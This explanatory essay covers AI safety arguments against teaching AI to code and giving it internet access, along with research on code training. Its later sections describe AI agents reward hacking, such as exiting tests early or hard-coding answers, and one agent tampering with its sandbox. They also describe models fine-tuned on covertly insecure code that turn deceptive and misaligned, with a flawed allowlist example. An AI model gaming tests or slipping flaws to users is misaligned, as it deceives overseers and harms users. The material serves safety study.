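# Restricting AI's ability to write code, and the added risk of internet access

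## Where the rule against teaching AI to code comes from

Some AI safety researchers hold that developers of powerful artificial intelligence should not teach it to write computer programs and should not connect it to the internet. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, put both rules at the head of a "Don't-do-list" that TIME magazine published on 25 April 2023. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, offered the list as a summary of conventional past wisdom on how to avoid a runaway in machine intelligence. It has four items, each with a reason:

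- Don't teach it to code, because coding makes recursive self-improvement easier. The phrase means AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones.
- Don't connect it to the internet. The AI should learn only the minimum it needs to help people, and should not learn how to manipulate them or gain power.
- Don't give it a public API (an application programming interface, through which other people's software can call on the model), because bad actors could then build it into their own code.
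- Don't start an arms race, because a race rewards every competitor for putting speed ahead of safety.

The industry, Tegmark added, had already broken all four.

Tegmark has different reasons for the first two items. He worries about code because of how capable an AI might become, and about the internet because of what an AI might learn about people and then do to them. Someone who thinks self-improvement is a remote prospect could drop the first rule and keep the second without contradiction.

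The second reason is also about what a model learns, since a stored copy of the web would teach it just as much about manipulating people as a live connection would. Twelve days earlier, Tegmark had described the danger differently in an interview that the podcaster Lex Fridman released as *The Case for Halting AI Development* (2023). In an excerpt titled *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, he spoke of letting an AI visit websites, download things on its own and talk to people, all of which require a live connection. He treated manipulation as the subject of a separate rule, which he credited to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had argued against teaching AI anything about human psychology. In TIME, Tegmark combined the two rules into one item, although they call for different measures, since Russell's limits what goes into a model and a rule against connection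 limits what it can reach.

Tegmark told Fridman that "a lot of safety researchers" had warned for years against teaching AI to write code, but he didn't name any. The argument behind that warning predates his remark by nearly sixty years, and its author wanted such a machine built.

### Good's argument

Irving John Good was a British mathematician who worked as a statistician on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

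Up to the last step the argument is close to a matter of definition. A critic can deny that anyone will ever build such a machine, or can question the move from "could design a better machine" to "explosion", which needs an assumption about speed. The essayist Scott Alexander made that assumption visible in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction to the subject for lay readers. He imagined an AI that starts on 1 January with one research breakthrough every nine days and works about 10% faster after each. If each wait is nine tenths as long as the one before, the waits form a geometric series:

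9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90 days

An unlimited number of breakthroughs would occur before the start of April. By Alexander's count, the rate would reach one per second late on 29 March. This result depends on the gain from each breakthrough staying at 10%. If each breakthrough also takes a ninth more work than the last, the two effects cancel, so breakthroughs keep arriving every nine days and there is no explosion. Alexander acknowledged that extending a trend beyond the point where it holds was a real risk in this kind of reasoning, and he presented the loop as one possibility among several.

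Good did not propose a prohibition in response to this. He opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and his only condition was that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The rule against teaching AI to code is a later inference. An AI system is largely software, so people who design a better one spend much of their time writing and testing programs, and a model that cannot program lacks a skill the loop requires. Tegmark added that people have long used each year's technology to build the next year's, and he expected this cycle to shorten from years to weeks or hours as fewer humans remained in it.

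The inference has a weakness, because AI research also takes experiments, chips and judgement about what to try. "Copying itself and improving itself" covers the evidence on how much of that work models now do.

### Boxing and stunting

The rule against an internet connection comes from proposals to confine an AI, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gathered in his 2014 book. In a commentary that year for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher explained that Bostrom divided the possible safeguards into two kinds. Developers can limit what an AI is able to do, which Bostrom called capability control, or they can shape what it is motivated to do. Either way, they must act before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards its advantage may be too large for anyone to restrain it.

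*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) described four kinds of capability control. Boxing places the system in "an environment in which it is unable to cause harm". Incentive methods give it strong reasons not to cause harm. Stunting reduces the system's internal abilities, such as its speed, memory or the information available to it. Tripwires detect an attempted breach and react automatically.

In these terms, disconnecting an AI from the internet is boxing, and not teaching it to program is stunting. Tegmark's first item therefore combines Good's reason with a method from Bostrom's catalogue. His second item, as he worded it for TIME, is mostly stunting too.

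Objections to both methods are about as old as the methods. Participants in an online reading group on Bostrom's book discussed them in *Superintelligence 13*, where one recalled Bostrom's point that it is hard to stunt an AI enough to prevent it from improving itself while keeping it useful. Boxing runs into a similar problem. Alexander imagined a superintelligence sealed in a cave with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to, and called it "possibly safe but definitely useless". If its owners ask it for a cure for cancer, then manufacture the chemical it recommends and inject it into millions of people, the AI has affected the outside world without an internet connection.

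Other developers are also a problem. *Superintelligence 13*, the guide to the reading group's session, likened capability control to slowing down research: it gains time, but an unconstrained AI overtakes the constrained one as soon as somebody else is less careful. The objection is that boxing may be of little use even if it works, and how strong the objection is depends on whether anyone uses the extra time.

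In his interview with Fridman, Tegmark retold a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, about sceptics who took it for granted that companies would confine a powerful AI. They used to call Yudkowsky foolish for worrying, saying that developers who got hold of a really strong AI would obviously keep it in a box and never connect it to the internet.

### From writing code to acting on a network

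People who talk about "AI that codes" tend to blur distinctions that are central to the history since 2021. Fixing a small bug is enough to show them. Suppose an online shop has a function, a short named piece of program, that averages a product's customer ratings by adding them up and dividing by how many there are. For a new product with no ratings, the function divides by zero and crashes.

A language model is a program that, given some text, predicts what text is likely to come next, one fragment at a time. It learns to do this from very large collections of text, which usually include computer code. Its skill at writing, reading and repairing programs is called its code ability. Suppose a programmer asks a model for help with a function, and it produces a corrected version that checks for an empty list first. The model has not yet changed the programmer's software. OpenAI's *ChatGPT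 plugins* (2023) states that the only thing such models can do "out-of-the-box" is emit text, and that another process must carry out any instructions in that text. So far that process is the programmer, who reads the function, pastes it in and runs it.

Developers can hand the programmer's part to software. They surround the model with an ordinary program that scans its output for code, runs the code and returns the outcome to the model as further text. This is code execution: the model's programs run instead of merely appearing on a screen. Repeating the exchange turns the model into an agent, a model that works in a loop. Each turn of the loop has the same steps:

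1. The surrounding program gives the model the task and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model produces text that names the next action, such as running the shop's tests.
3. The surrounding program carries out that action.
4. The surrounding program adds the result to the record, an error message for example, and goes back to the first step.

On its first turn, the agent might open the file. On the second, it runs a test, a small program that calls the function with an empty list, and the division by zero shows up. On the third, it edits the function, and on the fourth, it runs the test again, which passes. The agent then reports that it has finished, and no one needs to have checked its work before that point.

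A mistaken command could delete the shop's customer records, so developers usually run these commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program inside it can reach or change. The sandbox might hold a copy of the shop's code but none of its customer data. A sandbox is itself software, so it can have flaws and may not always enforce those limits.

Suppose the test needs a library, a package of ready-made code, that the sandbox lacks. An agent with network access can download it. Network access is any route by which a model's programs or tools can exchange data with computers outside their own environment. The agent's request leaves the sandbox, and the library comes in along with anything else its publisher has included. The developer can restrict this access with an allowlist, a list of the only destinations the sandbox may contact, and put only the server that hosts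 the library on it. Without an allowlist, the agent can contact any computer on the internet that will respond.

### How the rule lapsed

OpenAI broke the first rule openly in July 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a version of the company's GPT language models trained further on public code from GitHub. The researchers tested it on 164 short programming problems they had written by hand. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. GPT-3, the earlier general-purpose model, solved none, although the team had already noticed that it could write simple programs without being explicitly trained to. A version of Codex went into GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant.

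In 2021, Chen and colleagues taught a model to code and had to run its programs to score them. They treated this as a security risk because generated programs are often wrong and some of the public code on GitHub is malicious. They therefore ran the programs in a sandbox whose firewall blocked every connection in or out except those the experiment required.

The team also published a hazard analysis with seven headings, ranging from over-reliance and misalignment to environmental and legal questions, but not including recursive self-improvement. The team found that Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when a user's existing code contained subtle bugs, and that the gap widened in larger models. Chen and colleagues warned that a far more capable model, trained to win users' approval, might produce code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful. They judged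 that Codex did not materially lower the barrier for attackers to create malicious software, but expected that stronger models would.

A year later, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) came closer to Good's concern in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. One hazard of code models they listed was faster progress in technical fields that might be destabilising or open to misuse. This description covers AI research, along with many other fields.

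The second rule gave way in smaller steps. *WebGPT* (December 2021) described an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the live web. It could send queries to a search engine and follow existing links, but could do nothing else online. The researchers limited it this way because a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. If the model ever did this by chance, reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever scores well on the tasks it tries, would probably strengthen the behaviour, even if no human had demonstrated it. The researchers rated the danger from this model as very low. They also cited Bostrom's book and concluded that the burden of proof for giving models web access should rise with their capabilities, "even at train time".

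By this point the developer had accepted a version of the old rule that replaced the ban with a sliding scale. Its next actions are a fair test of how the scale worked in practice.

On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, tools that its chatbot ChatGPT could use, including its own web browser and code interpreter. The interpreter ran the model's Python programs in a sandbox, with network controls that prevented them from reaching the internet. OpenAI acknowledged that this made the tool less useful and called it "the right initial tradeoff". The browser ran in a separate, isolated service and could make only GET requests, which fetch pages, so it could not submit forms. OpenAI claimed that this reduced certain risks without eliminating them. Its testers had already found ways to use unprotected plugins for spam, fraudulent email and prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material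 that an agent reads and the agent obeys it as an instruction.

Tegmark's list appeared a month later. He said the industry had broken every rule on it, and he was right about each one, since OpenAI had taught its models to code and had put them online. He didn't mention that OpenAI was still blocking internet access for the programs its models ran.

That separation lasted a little over four months for ChatGPT's users. OpenAI had applied it only to its own tool, and had opened the plugin system to outside developers, describing third-party plugins as a "safety-first" way of connecting its models to the world. On 1 August 2023, *ChatGPT Plugin by E2B* (Tizkova, 2023) presented a plugin that resembled the official code interpreter "but on steroids". It gave ChatGPT a sandboxed Linux machine with internet access, on which the model could run any terminal command.

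Tegmark blamed competition for the rules giving way. He thought company leaders were sincerely concerned but unable to resist commercial and geopolitical pressure, because "no player can pause alone". The plugin announcement suggests that OpenAI also had a simpler motive, which was to offer useful tools that people wanted. Users had been asking for plugins, and OpenAI likened the code tool to "a very eager junior programmer working at the speed of your fingertips".

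### Three proposals that go by one name

"Don't let AI code" can mean three things. The first is to withhold the ability to code, so that the model could not write a repair to the ratings function at all. The second is to refuse code execution, so that the model may write the repair but a person decides whether to run it. The third is to refuse network access, so that the model may write the repair and test it any number of times, but only inside a sandbox with no connection to the outside.

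The systems of 2021 to 2023 show that developers can mix these freely.

| System | What runs the model's code | Contact with the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Codex as a writing aid, from Chen and colleagues | The programmer's own computer | Whatever that computer has |
| The browsing model of *WebGPT* | Nothing | Search queries and existing links |
| ChatGPT's code interpreter, from OpenAI | A sandbox | Blocked for the programs it runs |
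| The E2B plugin, as Tizkova described it | A sandboxed Linux machine | Available |

In the first row, a programmer who pastes in the model's code and runs it on an ordinary laptop gives it the laptop's internet connection, so preventing the model from running code does not by itself keep that code offline. The restriction does let a person read the code before it runs, but a busy programmer who approves everything adds almost no protection. Chen and colleagues listed over-reliance, in which people accept code that only looks right, among the main hazards of Codex.

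The proposals also act at different stages. Withholding code ability is a decision about training, and it holds wherever the model runs, including on a thief's computer. Limits on execution and connection apply to the model's surroundings. A developer can set them differently for each task and loosen them within minutes, and so can anyone else who controls the machine. Tegmark's list covers training and connection but not execution, although a model's code has no effect until something runs it. He has since worked on AI-written code that comes with a mathematical proof of its correctness, so the first item on his list does not fully represent his views on the subject.

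Tegmark gave the two rules separate reasons, so a reader could weigh them one at a time, but the more vivid scenarios involve both coding and internet access. In the interview with Fridman, Tegmark pictured an AI that keeps replacing its own software and, when it needs more hardware, rents it in the cloud and pays by selling services. Such an AI would need to be able to code to rewrite its software and an internet connection to rent the hardware. Alexander had already combined the two in 2016, when he recalled that the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin had turned a post on an internet forum into a multibillion-dollar fortune. He took that as a lower bound on what "superintelligent programmers with Internet access" might do.

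These cases are imagined, so they don't show how likely such harms are. They do raise the possibility of an interaction, meaning that a model that can both program and reach the internet is more dangerous than the separate risks of the two abilities added together. If there is no interaction, cutting the internet connection removes the dangers of the connection but not those of code. If the interaction is large, cutting either ability also removes the extra risk, so a developer unwilling to give up code could still reduce the risk a great deal by cutting the connection.

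## How models learn to code, and what else they learn from it

The drawbacks of withholding code ability depend on how a model acquires it and what else the model learns in the process. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that people have written, including many programs. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own programs and a computer checks whether they work.

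Both stages affect behaviour unrelated to programming. Code in pretraining may help a model reason, in which case the rule against teaching models to code would also weaken their reasoning. But RL on code can teach a model to cheat, and some kinds of code data have made models deceptive in ordinary conversation. Both the benefit and the harms are less general than they first sound.

### Pretraining on code

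A language model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. Suppose the training text contains a corrected version of the shop's ratings function, and the model has read as far as `if len(ratings) ==`, which begins a check on how many ratings there are. The next token is `0`. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the training program computes a loss from the probability of the right one:

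loss = −ln P(next token, given all the tokens before it)

A model that gave the zero a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.1. The training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

Training works the same way for code and prose. A model that reliably predicts the zero in code that handles an empty list has learned something about how programmers guard against that case, although nobody set out to teach this.

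Developers decide how much code to include in a model's training text. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual share at 10% to 30% of the pretraining text. The share has grown over time, from 4.5% in Meta's Llama 2 to 17% in Llama 3, according to *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025). Several earlier models not intended for programming, such as Google's PaLM, were also trained on code. Many developers believed that code improved a model's reasoning in general. If they were right, leaving code out would weaken a model's general reasoning as well as its programming.

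### What code adds to other skills

Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tested that belief by pretraining 64 models of 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In one experiment, they trained six models on 200 billion tokens each and varied only the share of code. The table gives each model's change in score relative to the model trained without code.

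| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.4% higher, the best result | 3.4% lower |
| 75% | Gain roughly maintained | 31% lower |
| 100% | 18.3% lower | 86% lower |

Programming scores rose steadily with the share of code in the training data, and the model trained without code scored zero. World knowledge fell because code displaced the prose that contains the facts.

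The order of training matters too. The team's best recipe for general use trained a model first on equal parts code and text, then on a mix with only 10% code. This model scored 8.2% higher on reasoning and 4.2% higher on world knowledge than one trained only on text. These are relative gains, so an 8.2% improvement would raise a score of 50 to about 54. Programming improved twelvefold, but that figure means little because the text-only model could barely program.

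Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, asked whether the losses came from the code or only from the missing prose. They trained 374-million-parameter models in two settings. In the competitive setting, code replaced prose and the total stayed at 132 billion tokens. In the additive setting, every model saw the same 132 billion tokens of prose, and code was added to that.

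In both settings, more code helped models do arithmetic and translate sentences into a formal notation, but hurt them on tasks such as working out what a speaker implied or answering general-knowledge questions. The second group of models had seen just as much prose as a model without code, so a lack of prose can't fully explain the harm. Across a broad collection of multiple-choice tasks, code made the results more uneven and raised the best quarter of them, but the change in the average was not statistically significant.

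In 2026, Zhao and colleagues disputed that code improves reasoning at all. They assembled 10 trillion tokens and separated pure code (standalone programs, stripped of comments) from material that mixes code with explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. Earlier researchers had grouped the two together. Zhao's team removed only the pure code and replaced it with more of everything else.

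On mathematical tests, the model trained with pure code scored 14.38% lower on average than the one trained without it. The gap was widest on difficult problems, at 22.64% on the MATH benchmark and 47.16% on OlympiadBench. On the simpler word problems of GSM8K, the model trained with pure code scored 0.4% higher. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the mixed material, some of which Aryabumi's team had counted as code, probably explains much of the benefit others had found.

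The model trained without code may have done better at maths because "everything else" included mathematics, which gave it more practice. The experiment shows that pure code was a poor use of a fixed training budget for teaching maths, but not that training on code makes a model worse at it.

Researchers have also used fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, to study which features of code help models reason. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,331 fine-tuning experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The training data included ordinary prose, intact code and about a dozen altered versions of that code. Disrupting the code's structure, for instance by deleting all the spaces and line breaks, hurt performance more than disrupting its meaning with nonsense names or irrelevant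 comments. Pseudocode (an informal outline of a program that no computer can run) and flowcharts often worked as well as real code for everything except writing programs. The same steps written as ordinary prose generally did worst.

Another of Zhao's experiments fits this. The team trained a simple classifier to recognise code, then used it to pick out mathematical texts with a similarly rigid layout. When those texts replaced ordinary mathematical ones, average maths scores rose by 17.56% and programming scores fell by only about 1%. Orderly sequences of explicit steps may therefore be what helps a model reason, with code as one convenient source among several.

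Newer work still finds a benefit from code, though. In *How code helps different tasks?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on code alone, and all six improved at answering questions, by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points on average. Results in mathematics and programming were mixed. Qwen3, for example, gained 1.4 points in mathematics but lost 6.5 in programming. The question-answering gains came largely from two of the five tests, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

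### A model trained without code

Leaving code out of the training data seems practical for a model that doesn't need to write software. The model would lose the ability to write programs and perhaps a few per cent on reasoning, and its developer might recover some of the loss by training on other structured text. Bostrom argues that it is hard to stunt an AI enough to matter while keeping it useful. His argument is weaker here than it would be against a limit on, say, memory, but it applies fully when customers want software written.

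This conclusion may not hold for commercial models, because most of the models in these experiments were far smaller and trade-offs can change with size. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. At 240 million parameters, a mixture that improved one benchmark often worsened others of the same kind, but at a billion parameters, related benchmarks tended to improve together. The losses and gains from code might shift in the same way at a hundred times that size, but no one has published a frontier-scale model trained without code that would settle the question.

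The experiments also measured how well models answer questions, but an agent has to act. It usually does so by writing a tool call, a short structured message that names an action and its details. Tool calls are full of braces, colons and quotation marks, which are common in code and rare in prose. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a study of small models, suggests that this is why a model pretrained heavily on code produces the format easily, while one trained mostly on prose gives each character a low probability. A model trained without code could therefore be worse at booking a train or searching a database, even though neither task involves programming. This explanation is still a proposal, and some fine-tuning on tool calls might fix the problem.

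Deleting program files from the training data would weaken a model's ability to code without necessarily eliminating it, because code also appears in other kinds of text. Zhao's team's "no code" models were still trained on notebooks and programming discussions, and GPT-3 learned simple programming before anyone set out to teach it. "Limiting the ability to code" discusses how far filtering can go.

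### Learning from tests

A pretrained model imitates the code it has read, including its bugs. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for writing code that works. Programming suits this kind of training because a test can check code in seconds, without a human grader.

The experiments in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) show how little a developer needs. The researchers took 1,461 problems from a collection of programming-contest questions and turned the sample inputs and outputs of each into at most ten assertions, statements that must hold when the program runs. They then trained models on these problems for 500 rounds. Larger tasks use an agent that works on a whole software project. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one such set-up, in which the agent types commands into a sandbox with no network connection. Applied to the shop's ratings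 function, one attempt, or episode, would run like this:

1. The training program starts a fresh sandbox that contains the shop's code. It tells the model that the page for new products crashes and asks for a repair.
2. The model works in the usual agent loop until it has edited the function, then submits its work.
3. A verifier runs the tests. One checks that ratings of 4 and 5 average 4.5, and another checks that an empty list no longer causes a crash.
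4. The model earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails.
5. The training program adjusts the model's parameters so that the actions in successful attempts become more likely.

In the last step, the training program needs to know how good an attempt was compared with the alternatives. A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model try each task several times and scores every attempt against the group:

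advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes what the model did in the successful attempts more likely and what it did in the failed ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

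Because nobody has shown the model a correct repair, RL can make it a better programmer than the people whose code it read in pretraining. For the same reason, RL can also reinforce solutions that its designers would have rejected.

### How tests teach a way round

The reward in this episode depends on whether the tests pass, and a model can pass them without repairing the function. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes two ways that models can do this in a weakly protected environment. A program can end the test run with a signal that means "success" before any test has checked anything. Or it can recognise the inputs that the tests use and return the expected answers. For example, the shop's function could return 4.5 whenever it received a 4 and a 5, without calculating the average. Both are forms of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that the designers did not intend.

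Such a trick can spread quickly because the formula above gives each success a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If a fraction p of the attempts pass, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). Suppose a task is so hard, or its tests so faulty, that seven honest attempts fail, while an eighth exits early and earns the reward. The average is then 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with the +1.73 that each honest success earned when two attempts passed. If no honest attempt can pass a task, the model can learn only to cheat on it.

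A model can learn to cheat without wanting to. It tries different actions, and training reinforces those that removed an obstacle to the reward. Sometimes the obstacle is a bug in the shop's code, and sometimes it is the test itself or a restriction on the sandbox. The logs in *What Broke & Why* include a case where the agent tried a command that controls whether files can be changed and that can disable the environment or rig the tests. The paper recommends filtering the commands an agent may run, in addition to using a sandbox.

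Some researchers measure cheating by building tasks that can't be completed honestly. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), an agent must write a function to a specification. Four tests agree with the specification and one contradicts it. The instructions say that all the tests must pass and that the agent must not modify them. A correct function always fails one test, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

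*EvilGenie* (2025) tested three proprietary coding agents on more normal work and found reward hacking in all of them. The agents hard-coded test answers in 0% to 2.1% of cases on clearly worded problems and 22.2% to 44.4% on ambiguous ones. The figures for ambiguous problems are all multiples of one ninth, so they may rest on very few problems. But a higher rate makes sense there, because when the task is unclear, an agent can still see what the tests require.

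On the same benchmark, Anthropic's more capable reasoning models did less reward hacking. Anthropic may have trained the habit out of them, but *EvilGenie* could not rule out that better models have less need to cheat on these problems and would still cheat on harder ones.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that when a model learned to reward hack in the company's own production RL, it also began to misbehave more broadly. This is more serious for a developer than the nuisance of a model that exploits faulty tests to cheat on programming exercises.

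*Shallow Beliefs* followed up that work with a design that separates cheating from coding. Its researchers took 103 programming problems and made their test cases incorrect. One group of models trained in an environment where the tricks described above were available, and another trained in the same environment with the loopholes closed. Both groups wrote code throughout training, so a difference between them points to the hacking rather than to programming itself. It also points to the most obvious remedy, writing tests that a model can't get round. Developers have good reason to do that anyway, because a model that cheats has not learned the task.

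No one can promise to find every loophole, so researchers have looked for ways to keep the cheating from spreading to other behaviour. In one attempt, *Shallow Beliefs* first trained models on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. One was a mock magazine article about how AI safety researchers had learned to love exploits. The researchers hoped that a model with this belief could cheat on a test without coming to see itself as bad, but the documents did not prevent the wider misalignment.

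Inoculation prompting, which the Anthropic team also used, changes the instructions instead. During training, the developer adds a line to the prompt that invites or permits the unwanted behaviour, then removes it afterwards. The model is less likely to learn the behaviour as a general habit because it was following an instruction. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this on arithmetic puzzles in which a model could either solve the puzzle or tamper with the file that checks the answer. With the added line, two models tampered with the file in nearly 100% of attempts. When the researchers removed the line, the tampering almost disappeared.

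That result is about the cheating itself, in two fairly small models. Inoculation is also a poor substitute for repairing the tests, because a model that exploits the loophole in nearly every training attempt gets hardly any practice at the real task.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

The most quoted evidence that training on code can make a model behave harmfully is a 2025 report by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, without using RL. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code but also became toxic and problematic in response to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised in programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas.

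*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) includes a mundane example of the training data. A user asks for help with a program that collects alerts from a web address if it is on an allowlist. The assistant writes a pattern that seems to admit only addresses ending in ".mycompany.com". But a full stop in this notation stands for any character, so an attacker who registers "evil-mycompany.com" gets through. The assistant provides the code without mentioning the flaw. One dataset contains about 6,000 examples of this kind.

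*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, and the model did worse on all six benchmarks used. Misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and 13.4 on the researchers' own alignment benchmark. The researchers took this order as a hint that the model treats supplying insecure code without disclosing the flaws as close to deceit.

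The effect is far from universal. The same work cites a 2025 result in which insecure code produced no emergent misalignment in another model, Qwen3-32B. When the researchers trained each of a range of models twice with different random seeds, some showed the effect in only one run. Models that started out better aligned deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60), possibly in part because they had more room to get worse.

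Betley and colleagues included two control conditions, which matter more for the rule against teaching AI to code than their main result does. They trained some models on secure code and others on examples of insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither kind of training made the models broadly misaligned.

In the original examples, the assistant slips flawed code to an unsuspecting user. In the educational condition, it gives the same code to a teacher who wants it for a class, which is helpful. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the educational examples go on to write insecure code about as often as models trained on the originals. Only the models trained on the originals behaved badly in conversation, because those examples implied that the assistant would betray its users.

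Later explanations build on this idea. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked inside models for patterns of activity corresponding to a kind of character. It found several "misaligned persona" features, including a toxic persona feature that was particularly effective in controlling the behaviour. On this account, a model that must predict treacherous answers adjusts most easily by adopting the character of someone who would give them, and it then answers other questions in that character too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the character from a model that had not yet been misaligned, and argues that the character is therefore present before the fine-tuning starts.

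Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated where the malicious character comes from. Strengthening individual features in well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and weakening them brought misaligned models back to nearly normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activates the same features, they found stories about villains and domination. If they are right, a model learns how a malicious character behaves mainly from prose, and insecure code only triggers that behavior.

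Training on data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports it in models trained on incorrect answers in many domains, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* in models trained on bad medical, sports and financial advice. A developer who removed all code from the training text would therefore still have to worry about data such as bad medical advice. Training on code does not always cause emergent misalignment, so a developer who wants a model that can code can avoid this particular danger by controlling what kind of code the model sees and in what context.

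The effect also seems easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even data unrelated to safety, can undo it. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the misalignment until something in the context triggers it. The paper examined GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code mixed with harmless examples, and tested for such a trigger by putting ordinary questions into programming contexts, such as a web application template. *Inoculation Prompting* found a milder case in the educational models, which behaved normally until a prompt mentioned teaching a class on cybersecurity, when a small fraction of their answers became misaligned. A developer who tests a repaired model only in ordinary conversation could miss the problem, which would then surface in programming sessions,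 where a model is most likely to have tools that let it act.

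## Why code and a network connection together could be worse than each alone

The claim that internet access adds a disproportionate risk to a coding model can mean that the two together cause more harm than the sum of what each causes alone. It can also mean that the harm is too large for the benefit. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. For example, a combination that multiplies a danger may still be worth having if the danger was tiny to begin with. The section "What AI-written code is worth, and whether a restriction would hold" covers the benefit.

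### Four cases and a subtraction

Below, "code" means both code ability and code execution, and "network" means internet access. The online shop from the earlier example could use any of the four systems.

| System | What it does for the shop | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Answers the owner's questions as text | The owner follows bad advice |
| Code only | Repairs the ratings function in a sandbox with no connection | It wrecks its copy of the files, or returns a flawed program that the owner installs |
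| Network only | Reads suppliers' websites and fills in order forms one at a time | It orders the wrong stock, or types a customer's address into the wrong site |
| Both | Writes and runs a program that collects suppliers' prices and updates the live shop | It misprices every product within seconds, and could do the same to any other shop that accepts its login |

Let R stand for the harm to expect from a system over a fixed period, such as a year. The interaction is then:

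interaction = R(both) − R(code) − R(network) + R(neither)

R(code) and R(network) each include the harm that a plain chatbot would do anyway, so subtracting both removes that harm twice. The last term adds it back once.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system's expected harm is 1 with neither code nor a network connection, 3 with code only, 4 with a connection only and 20 with both. Code alone adds 2 and the connection alone adds 3, so without an interaction the expected harm with both would be 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The interaction adds the other 14. A developer who cuts the connection but keeps the code reduces the expected harm from 20 to 3 without giving up any programming that works offline.

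The result could also be zero or negative. It is negative when code and the network are two routes to the same harm. For example, an agent that can already leak the shop's customer list through a web form does no further damage by leaking it again with a program.

The answer depends partly on how one expects risks to combine. In the invented figures, code triples the baseline and the network quadruples it. If these effects multiplied, the system with both would score 12, and the formula would give 12 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6. Someone who thinks in ratios would call that no interaction. But a developer who wants to know how many incidents a restriction would prevent needs the subtraction, which gives a difference in incidents rather than a ratio.

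### What could make the whole larger than the parts

Code and a network connection could be worse together partly because a program with network access can operate any machine that will accept its messages. A browsing tool offers a short list of predefined actions, such as "open this link", but an agent that writes its own programs can combine actions in ways nobody planned for.

*NetAgent* (2026), which describes a system that analyses network traffic, gives an idea of how much this flexibility helps. One of the system's tasks is to detect attacks on websites. When the researchers replaced its ability to run code with fixed tool calls to the same library of functions, its F1 score fell by 26.57 points. F1 combines the share of attacks that a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Replacing the system's structured memory with plain notes lowered the score more, by 35.57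 points. The experiment measured usefulness on a defensive task and did not compare online and offline versions, but it suggests that an agent with harmful aims would lose a good deal of its effectiveness if it were limited to fixed tool calls.

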